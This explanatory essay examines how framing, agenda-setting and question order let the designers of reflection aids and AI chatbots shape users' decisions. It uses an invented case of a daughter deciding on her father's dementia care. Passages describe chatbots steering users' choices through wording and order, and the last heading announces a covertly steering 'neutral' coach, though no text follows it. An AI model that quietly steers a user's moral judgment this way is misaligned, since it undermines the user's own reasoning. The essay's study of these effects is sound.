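# How Designers' Values Enter AI Tools for Reflection Through Framing and Agenda-Setting

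## What a reflection aid decides before its user answers

A reflection aid is any tool, on paper or run by AI, that its makers intend to help a person think through a decision or a question of value without deciding it for them. Counsellors' worksheets of questions and hospital booklets that set out treatment options are examples, and many people now bring the same kinds of decisions to AI chatbots. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, takes the meaning of reflection from the philosopher John Dewey, who defined it as the active, persistent and careful consideration of a belief in the light of its grounds and consequences. The designer of an aid is whoever sets its questions, considerations, options and wording, including the people who train or prompt an AI model. These choices can convey the designer's values to the user even when every sentence is true and nobody gives advice.

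An adviser recommends the option she thinks best, and the person she advises can ask what she knows and what she stands to gain. Open persuasion has a visible goal, and Akhtar defines persuasive technology by its aim of changing attitudes or behaviour "toward a target". The designer of a reflection aid gives up both the recommendation and the target, so users have less reason to be on guard, because they state the conclusion in their own words. In practice these categories overlap, since a chatbot can begin with questions and end with a recommendation. Akhtar scored 134 interactive systems from 1996 to 2026 on seven qualities that support reflection, such as whether people set their own pace. Persuasive technology and systems for working with AI scored lowest, but Akhtar picked the systems as notable examples, so the ranking describes only that set.

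### Two openings for one decision

A woman's father has dementia and lives with her, and he now needs more care than she can manage alone. She must decide whether to keep caring for him at home or move him to a residential home. Years ago, when he was well, she promised him she would never put him in one. Below are the first lines of two reflection aids, written for this example. People who wish her well could have written either one, and neither makes a recommendation. Both give the same facts about Elm House, an invented home.

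> Looking after a parent with dementia is hard work, and carers often neglect their own health. How many hours did you sleep last night, and how much of your week do you spend caring for him? His needs will probably grow. You could continue as you are, or he could move to a home such as Elm House, where seven in ten new residents have settled within three months. How would you weigh his safety and your health against your wish to keep things as they have been?

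> Your father lives with someone he knows and trusts, and you once gave him your word. What did he ask you to promise, and what was he afraid of? A move to a strange place can distress a person with dementia. You could share his care with relatives and a day centre, bring in a live-in carer, or move him to a home such as Elm House, where three in ten new residents have still not settled after three months. How would you weigh the relief that a move would bring you against the promise it would break?

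A question cannot be false, but whoever picks the opening one has already judged what the decision is mainly about. Asking about sleep and hours makes it about how much a carer can bear, while asking about the promise makes it about what a daughter owes. The form of the question also matters, because people can give their hours of sleep as a number but need a story to describe a father's fear. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) drew on work on environmental values to argue that the neutral, direct question-and-answer format of surveys suits ethical values badly. If that holds for family decisions, a form with boxes and scales will bring out the daughter's tiredness more readily than her sense of obligation, whatever its designer intended.

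The considerations, meaning the reasons and facts that bear on the decision, are true in both openings. Carers do neglect their health, and moving can be distressing. Since no aid can raise everything, each designer had to judge what to leave out, and the omissions they share reveal as much about their judgments as the ones that differ. Neither opening mentions money or suggests finding out what the father wants now, and the second omission is a judgment about how much the present wishes of a man with dementia should count.

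The openings also offer different options. A daughter who has never heard of live-in care will not choose it after reading the first one, where home means carrying on exactly as she is. The designer may have had a decent reason to leave it out, since live-in care is expensive and raising it could be cruel to a family that cannot pay, but in that case the designer has decided for her what is realistic.

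The description of the tradeoff is perhaps the least noticeable of the four choices. The first opening describes her promise as a "wish to keep things as they have been", and the second describes her health as "relief". Each designer described one side in the strongest terms and the other in the weakest, though both phrases are accurate as far as they go. Both designers also asked her to weigh the two sides, which assumes that a promise can be weighed against a night's sleep. Some people reject that assumption about promises.

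A designer can do all this without a hidden purpose. A nurse who has watched carers collapse would write the first opening in good faith, and a chaplain who has sat with regretful families might write the second.

### Frames, agendas and the invariance rule

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by how someone describes a matter. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separated two kinds that earlier writers had often confused. Equivalence frames describe the same facts in different ways, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. The two sentences about Elm House are equivalence frames, and so are the two versions of the field's best-known experiment, on a disease expected to kill 600 people. Equivalence frames don't have to differ in being positive or negative. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, also counts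 changes of unit, so a fee of 200 pounds a day and a fee of 73,000 pounds a year would be equivalence frames for the same bill.

An emphasis frame is a true description that brings some considerations forward and leaves others in the background. In Druckman's example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether a speaker presents it as a question of free speech or of public safety. The two openings differ mostly in this kind of emphasis. In Brugman and a colleague's 2018 review of political framing experiments, about nine in ten of the frames tested were emphasis frames.

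Agenda-setting is influence through the choice of what people are asked to consider or decide, and in what order. The live-in carer's absence from the first opening is an example. Political scholars have long treated such absences as a form of power. Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, recalls E. E. Schattschneider's 1960 view that the most fundamental political conflict is the struggle over what to fight about. Agenda-setting is hard to separate from emphasis framing, and Brugman reports that some scholars want to stop studying emphasis frames for that reason. A rough division is enough for a reflection aid. An emphasis frame is how the designer describes a matter, and agenda-setting is the choice of whether and when it comes up.

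Equivalence frames are troubling because they can lead people to violate description invariance, the requirement that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman observed that theorists had questioned other axioms of rational choice but accepted this one, usually without stating it. They treat two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them as describing the same problem. By that test, a daughter breaks the rule if she leans towards Elm House on reading "seven in ten have settled" and away from it on reading "three in ten have still not settled".

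People can choose differently when the same facts are described in different ways. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which respondents compared surgery with radiation therapy for lung cancer. Radiation had more support among those who saw the results as death rates than among those who saw the same results as survival rates. They explain this by saying that the mind has no routine for turning descriptions of options into one standard form, as vision does when a white circle seen from an angle in dim light still looks white and round. Readers therefore don't automatically convert "three in ten have not settled" into "seven in ten have settled."

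Brugman draws on Sher and McKenzie (2006) to point out that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information, because a listener learns something from the speaker's choice between them. A daughter who reads that seven in ten residents have settled may reasonably infer that the designer thinks well of Elm House. On this account her response is not a mistake, but the designer's opinion has still reached her without anyone stating it.

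Description invariance can't settle what to emphasize, because the daughter's lost sleep and her promise are not two descriptions of one fact. A designer can fix the Elm House sentence by printing both figures, but some question must still come first. Emphasis is not always a fault. Druckman concluded from the evidence available in 2001 that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, and an aid that raised no considerations would help no one. A good prompt may remind the daughter of a reason she already holds, but the designer still chooses which of her reasons it raises.

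### Whether the preference was there before the question

How much a designer can influence a user's answer through these choices depends on what was in the user's mind beforehand. On one view, which Baruch Fischhoff called a philosophy of articulated values, people have well-formed preferences about nearly any topic and can retrieve them from memory when asked (Schwarz, 1994). On the rival view, people construct many preferences as they answer. Slovic's review of the evidence, *The Construction of Preference*, borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

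Much of that research concerns gambles. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered players two bets. The safer one gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. The experimenters then asked for the lowest price at which players would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. The leading explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet. Tests partly support this, since these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of cash.

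Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect, and two teams eventually did, using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The daughter's decision has none of these features, since she will make it once or twice in her life and never see how the other course would have gone. The effect also occurs outside gambling. In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues, which Slovic reports, people considered an improvement in air quality and an upgraded computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference between the two questions. Asking people which option matters more to them can therefore produce a different ranking from asking how much each is worth to them.

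If the daughter already has a preference, a slanted aid may misreport it, but better questions or a week's thought may recover it. If she partly constructs her preference as she answers, the designer's questions help shape it. The two openings might then leave her with two different preferences, each sincerely hers, and with no earlier preference to show which opening misled her. Her feeling afterwards that she has found what she really thinks cannot show this either, because the questions helped produce that feeling. *Knowing What You Want* (1988) puts it this way: "the method becomes the message". The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic discusses, argued that a physician who lays out the options is helping to build the patient's preference and should do so consciously while avoiding domination, though he had no simple rule for how.

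Slovic limits the claim to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people build specific preferences out of more basic values. The daughter loved her father and took promises seriously before she opened any aid, but she has yet to work out how much each counts here. This middle position is the most plausible, and it leaves the designer real influence over what she has yet to settle. Simon and colleagues (2008) also found that the shifts in preference people undergo while making a decision are short-lived. They were gone after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. That is more comfort to a person who can sleep on the question than to someone who signed the contract with Elm House that afternoon.

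### What AI adds to a worksheet

A printed worksheet has one set of questions, which a critic can read in full and a hospital can approve in advance, whereas an AI model composes its questions for each user. A daughter who first mentions her broken nights may get something like the first opening, and one who first mentions the promise may get something like the second, so the emphasis will seem to her to be her own. The designers set the model's tendencies through training and instructions, but nobody writes or reviews the individual questions. Many people seek guidance from AI. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, people asked for a view on what to do next. In another analysis, of 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic put the potential for severe loss of independent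 judgment at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject, but a count of extreme cases would miss the influence of a true and kindly question about sleep. After examining six widely used AI journaling apps and how users responded to them, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reflective Agency* that such tools shape people's understanding of themselves rather than merely supporting it. The toolkit in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), which helps designers think about the harms of AI products, uses no AI in the reflection itself, because its developers did not want the assumptions in a model's output to replace the designers' own judgment. The toolkit's fixed prompts also carry assumptions, but designers can read all of them.

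## The disease problem and whether careful thought removes framing effects

The makers of a reflection aid want people to think longer. If careful thought reduced the influence of wording, the thinking that a slanted aid prompts would partly undo its slant. Psychologists have tested this idea mostly with equivalence frames, which present the same facts in different words and so allow a clean comparison. The problem they use most often is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981.

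### Two versions of one choice

Respondents imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that experts expect to kill 600 people, and they choose between two programs to combat it. One group reads the version in the first row of the table below, and another reads the version in the second. The percentages who chose each program come from *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018).

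| Version | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody (28%) |
| Lives lost | "400 people will die" (22%) | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the sure programs in the two rows are the same. The gambles are also the same, since saving all 600 means nobody dies, and the chances are one in three and two in three in both rows. The gamble saves ⅓ × 600 + ⅔ × 0 = 200 people on average, the same number the sure program saves.

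A person can prefer either program without making a mistake. She may choose the sure one, for instance, because she dislikes gambling with lives. But her preference should not depend on which description she reads, and support for the sure program fell by 50 points when the description changed. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the respondents would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

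The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. Kühberger (2023) explains in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* that, under this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss counts for slightly less than the one before. The words "200 people will be saved" lead readers to start from 600 deaths and count the survivors as gains. Saving 600 then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 seems worse than saving 200 for certain. The words "400 people will die" lead readers to start from no deaths and count the deaths as losses. Losing 600 then feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-in-three chance of losing 600 seems better than losing 400 for certain.

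In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people value a gain at its size to the power 0.88, and a loss the same way but multiplied by −2.25. If people take the chances at face value, the sure 200 lives are worth about 106 and the gamble about 93, while the sure 400 deaths come to about −439 and the gamble to about −418. In this calculation, the preference reverses because each further life adds less weight. People often credit loss aversion, the greater weight of losses, but the factor of 2.25 multiplies both losses alike, so it can't change which is worse.

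Prospect theory leaves some results unexplained. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when the first version's description of the gamble omits the branch that saves nobody. Under prospect theory that branch has a value of zero, so omitting it should make no difference. Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory fits this result better. It holds that readers reduce the numbers to a gist. In the first version, the sure program saves some people and the gamble saves some or nobody, so the sure program looks better. In the second version, some people die under the sure program and some or nobody dies under the gamble, so the gamble looks better.

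Another objection is that readers do not take the two versions to state the same facts. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean at least 200. Likewise, "400 people will die" may be read as at least 400. At least 200 survivors is better than the gamble's average and at least 400 deaths is worse, so someone who reads both sentences this way has a good reason to choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second. In a 2014 experiment that Mandel and Kapler describe, this was the most common reading, and the people who held it showed the usual framing effect. People who took the numbers as exact did not, and a minority who read them as "at most" showed the reverse.

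This objection implies that people who write aids could solve the problem by describing options completely. The evidence is divided. In Kühberger's own experiments, the effect disappeared when the description of the sure program included the missing 400 people. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, replicated and extended his 2024 experiments with a colleague and still found the effect, so incomplete descriptions can't be the whole explanation.

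### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In 1998, Kühberger pooled more than 100 studies of risky choices, with about 30,000 participants, and found an effect of 0.31. He and Steiger repeated the analysis in 2018, correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly positive results. They expected a lower figure but got 0.52. A replication project that included every laboratory's result, positive or not, found 0.60.

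An effect of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* documents a survey with similar results from the coronavirus pandemic. About 66% of respondents chose the sure program when they read about lives saved, and 37% when they read about lives lost. The effect is smaller than in 1981 but very stable. When DeKay and colleagues varied the stakes in 2022, using money, animals and crops as well as human lives, the gap averaged about 26 percentage points.

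The evidence for framing effects on moral judgments in general is less certain. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an effect size of 0.50 when different people saw each frame. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, and adjusting for them reduced the estimate to 0.22. Most of the evidence is also far removed from everyday moral decisions, such as a daughter weighing a promise to her father. Of 243 measurements, 116 used the original disease problem and 91 used a modified version. Only 25 involved no risk to human life, and their average effect size was 0.43.

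The Elm House sentence, "seven in ten new residents have settled", describes one feature of one option and involves no gamble. Psychologists call the effect of such descriptions attribute framing. Kühberger judges the evidence for it positive but thinner. He cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, in which positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (0.82) and almost none on what people intended to do (0.05).

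Political research shows a similar pattern, although most of the frames it studies differ in emphasis. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in more realistic studies that exposed people to competing frames. This is partly reassuring, since a person who comes to feel warmly about Elm House may still not sign the contract. But someone who uses a reflection aid alone usually sees only one designer's framing, and the aid is meant to turn her feelings into a decision.

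### Thinking harder about one description

Some evidence supports the hope that careful thought removes framing effects. In *Need for Cognition and Choice Framing Effects*, Smith and Levin (1996) gave people one of two wordings of a choice, about money in one experiment and medical treatment in the other. The wording changed the choices of people who scored low on a questionnaire measuring need for cognition, which is a person's liking for effortful thinking, but it did not affect people who scored high.

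Mandel and Kapler describe two studies designed to prompt careful thought. In Takemura's 1994 experiment, the framing effect vanished among participants who wrote a justification for their choice in the disease problem. In a 2008 study of medical decisions by Almashat and colleagues, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing reduced the effect. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* reports that time pressure enlarged the effect when participants chose among gambles, whether or not real money was at stake. Across three studies in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, more deliberation was associated with a smaller framing effect.

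LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, thought the field had accepted this conclusion too quickly, since earlier studies used only one or two problems and had conflicting results. They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven well-known framing problems, showing them only one version of each, and measured each student's need for cognition. Half of the students also had to briefly explain each choice.

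Wording changed the answers to all seven problems. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about lives lost. Students who enjoyed thinking were influenced by the wording as often as students who did not, and giving reasons did not reduce the effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 statistical interactions for signs that thinking weakened the framing effect. Only one was significant, and it showed the opposite. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, the wording had a clear effect only on the students who had to explain their choice. One such result in 28 could easily be chance, but nothing in the study suggests that explaining a choice reduces framing effects.

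Later studies of thinking style found similar results. Mandel and Kapler used people's full scores because they objected to the common practice of sorting people into high and low scorers, which throws away information and can create or hide effects. They also wrote "exactly" into the options to rule out the "at least" reading. In their version, a 600-dollar investment had gone bad, and people could keep exactly a third of it or gamble on keeping everything. They tested 190 undergraduates and 316 online workers on five measures, including need for cognition, comfort with numbers and the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. No measure predicted whether a person's choice followed the frame. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* describes a study in which scores on the scales of thinking and risk style were also unrelated to how many choices changed with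 the frame.

Some of the favourable evidence also looks weaker on a closer reading. In an earlier experiment by Takemura (1993), participants who had written justifications still chose the gamble 54% of the time in one version and 81% in the other. Sieck and Yates (1997) reduced the effect, but only by making people contemplate the problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and an 18-point gap remained in the disease problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that Smith and Levin's high scorers still showed a trend towards the effect, and that experts have proved as susceptible as novices in several fields.

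The findings on haste and on effort conflict less than they seem to. *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a research poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,846 people answered both versions of several framing problems in two sessions at least a day apart. The experimenters made some of them decide fast and others slowly, and let a control group go at its own pace. The slow group gave more consistent answers than the fast group, but was no more consistent than the control group. Rushing people makes them more susceptible to wording, and slowing them below their normal pace helps little. An aid may therefore help people who would otherwise decide in a hurry, simply by taking up their time, but its designers can't count on users' further effort to correct for the way it describes a choice.

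### Why reflection can stay inside the frame

Query theory offers one explanation for why thinking harder does so little to remove framing effects. According to the theory, people form a preference by silently asking themselves a series of questions, such as what favors the sure program and then what favors the gamble, and answering from memory. The first question brings up more reasons, and those reasons make it harder to recall others afterwards. A frame influences a choice partly by affecting which question comes first. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved starts with what is good about saving them, then thinks of fewer reasons to take the gamble.

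Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, combined results from 27 papers. Frames changed the order in which people called up reasons, with an effect of 0.34 across 11,202 participants. The order and content of the reasons accounted for part of the frame's influence on choice. When experimenters changed the order themselves, the frame's effect fell from 0.92 to 0.39. This is the strongest evidence that the order contributes to framing effects, because the experimenters controlled it rather than only observing it.

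If the theory is right, an instruction to think harder may entrench a frame. The daughter who reads that seven in ten residents have settled will probably think first of the company and the trained staff. When the aid then asks why she leans towards Elm House, she writes down those reasons, and they look like her own careful thought. The direct evidence for this prediction is thin. LeBoeuf and Shafir's cancer problem is at most one example of it, and in their other problems writing reasons mostly left the framing effect unchanged.

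The theory may also explain why Almashat's participants did better than LeBoeuf and Shafir's. People explaining a choice need reasons for only one side, whereas people listing the advantages and disadvantages of every treatment must search their memory for reasons on both sides before they have a choice to defend. A designer could go further and first ask for the reasons that the description makes hard to recall. But the designer must then decide which side the description has put at a disadvantage, and for an emphasis frame that means judging what deserves attention.

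### Seeing both descriptions

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude a review of framing research by observing that framing effects are not inevitable, since people can always reframe an issue for themselves. Judging by the experiments above, most people don't do this unprompted, so a designer might show them the other description. Showing people another description is a different remedy from having them think more, although researchers have sometimes confused the two. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that Stanovich and West reported in 1998 that people with greater cognitive ability avoid framing effects. But Stanovich and West measured whether people gave the same answer to both versions, so the first version could still have influenced them.

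In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and new names for the programs. Among students high in need for cognition, 79% gave the same answer both times, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording of the first version influenced both groups equally. Overall, 25% of students chose the gamble if they first read about lives saved, and 57% did if they first read about lives lost. Students high in need for cognition were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before and at sticking to their answer, which the first wording had already influenced. When Levin and colleagues put a week between the versions in 2002, need for cognition made no difference to consistency.

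Putting the gain and loss versions on one page makes it easier to see that they describe the same choice. Lawson and colleagues did this in one arm of their experiment, for half of the problems on each day, and people became more consistent. They then varied which version came first on the page. People who read the gains first became more likely to choose the sure option in both versions, so they seemed to have chosen an answer from the first description and repeated it for the second. Two people can therefore each be consistent and still disagree because the designer showed them different versions first. The same problem arises for any side-by-side display, including the tables in medical decision aids.

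Another way is to put both facts into one sentence. In 2001 Druckman described the sure program as saving 200 people while 400 die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger cautions that nobody can tell from this whether the effect disappeared because of the two words, "saved" and "die", or the two numbers. The distinction hardly matters to a designer, since the Elm House sentence can include both words and both figures. This is the best remedy available for equivalence frames, because it takes little effort and requires no judgment about which figure the reader ought to care about. One figure still has to come first, and Lawson's result suggests that the order may matter a little.

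Emphasis frames can't be corrected in the same way. The daughter who reads both openings has more considerations, but she can't work out how much each should count by checking for consistency. Seeing a rival emphasis probably still helps her, since Amsalem and Zoizner found that competing frames had only small effects. But somebody has to choose which rival emphasis she sees, whereas the facts about Elm House determine the second equivalence frame.

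### The same frames in a chat

Two papers from 2026 report experiments in which a chatbot presented the choices. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people made decisions in either a simple or a complex dialogue. Framing like that in the disease problem had a strong effect in complex dialogues and a weak one in simple dialogues. This fits the finding that haste enlarges the effect, if complex conversations leave people with less attention. Attribute framing, the kind in the Elm House sentence, had a weak effect in simple dialogues and none in complex ones. The strongest result was for messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the costs of failing to act. Kühberger's review finds very small effects for such messages across many earlier studies, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

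The experiments in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot presenting one option as the existing state of affairs. In a choice between colleges, this raised the share who picked one college from 53% to 70%, a smaller effect than in the original study on paper. In a choice between investments, it made no difference. This is not a pure equivalence frame, because it changes who would have to act as well as the wording. The first opening still describes an option to the daughter this way, with the words "could continue as you are".

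An AI model might also help by spotting a frame its user has missed, but models are themselves susceptible to framing. *CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 that found framing effects in language models comparable to those in people. In some cases the effects were larger in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The models people use now are newer and may do better. If the weakness persists, a daughter who tells a chatbot that three in ten residents never settle, and asks for help seeing the matter afresh, may get questions biased by her own wording. Designers can instruct a model to restate every such figure in both positive and negative forms before it asks anything. This wouldn't help a daughter who begins with the promise, because her opening contains no figure to restate.

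## Survey questions, and a chatbot that steered moral judgments by asking questions

A designer can restate a figure in both positive and negative forms, but reflection aids mostly ask questions, and many questions contain no figures. Pollsters have long known that a small change to a question can change the answers of a large public. In 1940 the American researcher Donald Rugg asked a random half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column Frankovic wrote as director of surveys at CBS News, reports that 75% would not allow such speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the two questions are equivalence frames, yet their results differed by 21 points.

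### Forbid, allow and the undecided

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the same two words again in the 1970s, and other researchers did so in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% of people agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In the United States that year, 19% would forbid marriages between black and white people and 32% would not allow them. But the gap was only one point when the same American survey asked about a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow. Frankovic regards gaps of ten points or more as the exception.

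Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's view that the word "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Frankovic adds that "allow" can suggest approval as well as permission, and that people without a strong opinion tend to endorse neither verb. Her last explanation is the most relevant to reflection aids, because people turn to them when they are undecided. Suppose a chatbot asks the daughter whether she would rule out moving her father to Elm House. If she is unsure, she will probably say no, and she may also say no if it asks whether she would agree to the move. A pollster would only record her answer, but the chatbot builds its next question on it. It may ask what she would need from Elm House if she has declined to rule out the move, or how she could cope at home if she has declined to agree to it.

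Wording also affects answers to moral questions. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* reports a survey experiment in which some people read questions focused on the concept of assisted dying and others read questions focused on the context. Average support for legalizing it in cases of chronic disease was 29% higher with the context wording (3.67 against 2.84). This is closer to an emphasis frame than to Rugg's pair of verbs, because the two wordings bring different things to mind. The researchers also varied the order of the questions. People who began with the most controversial cases, such as tiredness of life, gave more support to the less controversial ones. Wording accounted for about 10% of the variation in answers and order for about 2.5%.

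### Four kinds of order effect

In 2002 David Moore of the Gallup Organization described four polls of about 1,000 people each. In each poll, random halves of the sample answered the same two questions in opposite orders. According to *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), Schuman and Presser had already named the consistency and contrast effects, and Moore identified the additive and subtractive effects. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) reproduces his percentages.

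| Effect | What respondents judged | Agreement when asked first | Agreement when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% |
| | Al Gore is honest and trustworthy | 68% | 60% |
| Contrast | Newt Gingrich is honest and trustworthy | 41% | 33% |
| | Bob Dole is honest and trustworthy | 60% | 64% |
| Additive | Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 41% | 53% |
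| | Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Pete Rose should be eligible for the baseball Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% |
| | Joe Jackson should be eligible for it | 45% | 33% |

When Gallup ran the poll in 1997, Clinton was president and Gore was his vice president. Each man's rating moved towards the other's, and the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3. People who have just judged one partner may feel they ought to judge the other the same way. Schuman and Presser's best-known case involves a similar sense of fairness. Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States after saying whether communist countries should let American reporters in. A chatbot could produce this effect by asking the daughter whether she would hold her own child to a promise like hers, and then whether she should hold herself to it. Few parents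 would say yes to the first question, and if she says no, she may find it harder to say yes to the second.

In the contrast effect the gap widens. Gingrich and Dole led the Republicans in Congress, and their ratings were 19 points apart when each was rated first but 31 points apart when each was rated second. Respondents seem to have judged the second man by his differences from the first. Frankovic, in *Why Question Order Changes Poll Results*, reports that 20% of Americans had a favorable opinion of Dole in January 1995 after answering questions about Clinton. A month later 40% did, after a question about Pat Buchanan, whom only 10% viewed favorably. News in the intervening month may account for some of that change. A chatbot will probably make Elm House look better to the daughter if it first asks her to picture her father on a crowded hospital ward, and worse if it first asks her to picture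 him at home with a live-in carer.

In the additive effect, each rating is higher when its question comes second, most likely because answering about one group's hostility makes people think of hostility in general. The daughter might report more anger towards her father after the chatbot asks how often he gets angry with her, and more anger from him after it asks about her own.

The subtractive effect lowers support for both items. Baseball had banned Rose and Jackson over gambling, and support for each fell by 12 points when people had just considered the other, perhaps because they were then thinking more about the offence than the player. If a chatbot asks the daughter whether she can forgive her brother for leaving the care to her, and then whether she could forgive herself for moving their father, the first question may make her less forgiving of herself.

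Nobody has tested these chatbot questions. A designer could not have used Moore's categories to predict that ratings of Clinton and Gore would converge while those of Gingrich and Dole moved apart. Schuman and Presser concluded in 1981 that order effects can be very large and are hard to predict.

### How one answer changes the next

In *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, Wang and Busemeyer (2013) propose a single explanation for all four effects, in which giving an answer changes the beliefs behind the next one. They represent a person's beliefs as an arrow of length one and each possible answer as a direction. The chance that the person says yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the "yes" direction. After the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of that answer.

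In their simplified example, the directions for "Clinton is honest" and "Gore is honest" lie 45 degrees apart, and a person begins with a 70% chance of saying yes about Clinton and a 96% chance of saying yes about Gore. Whichever answer she gives about Clinton, her arrow then lies 45 degrees from both of the Gore directions, so her chance of saying yes about Gore becomes cos² 45° = 50%. Likewise, if she answers about Gore first, her chance of saying yes about Clinton becomes 50%. The 26-point gap between the two politicians when each is asked about first therefore disappears when each is asked about second.

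The mathematics comes from quantum physics, but this doesn't show that people think in a quantum way, since Moreira and Wichert obtained the same results from an ordinary geometric model. The quantum model makes one precise prediction, that the share of people who give different answers to the two questions will be the same in both orders. In the Clinton–Gore poll it was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, and a team led by Wang later found the same regularity in 72 datasets. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves that the prediction also holds under a simpler process, in which some respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer as they would have if asked only the second question.

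If four in ten respondents had repeated themselves in this way, Clinton's rating would have risen from 50% to about 57% and Gore's would have fallen from 68% to about 61%, very close to what Gallup found. But repetition doesn't explain order effects in general. If it did, the effects would grow with the gap between the ratings two subjects get when each is asked about first, and Kang notes that survey data show almost no such relation (a correlation of 0.04). Repetition also can't produce contrast, since it only brings two ratings together.

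Both men did better when Gore came first, but the share of people who judged them differently stayed at about 22%. Whatever the right model is, the order must have mostly moved people between trusting both men and trusting neither, so the first question influenced the answers to both. *The cost of asking* describes experiments in which merely asking people to evaluate something changed their later judgments. A chatbot that keeps asking its user how she feels about each point can therefore change her later judgments as well as collect her views.

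### Where a conversation differs from a survey

Pollsters can't remove order effects, so they balance them across the whole sample by rotating the order of questions. Frankovic reports that CBS News does this with its questions about presidential candidates. This is enough for a pollster, but each respondent still hears the questions in only one order. The daughter wants to know what she thinks, and even if a chatbot rotated its opening questions across users, she would still get just one of them by chance.

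Surveys also have fixed wording, so everyone in one half of the sample hears the same question. Since respondents are assigned to the halves at random, any large difference between the halves must come from the question. A chatbot writes each question in response to the user's last message. If the people it asks about sleep lean more towards residential care, the question may have moved them, or the chatbot may mostly ask it of carers who are already exhausted. Moore's polls also tested the influence of only one earlier question. A conversation may contain ten, each building on the last answer, and the polls did not test whether their effects add up or cancel out.

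### A "neutral" coach with instructions to steer

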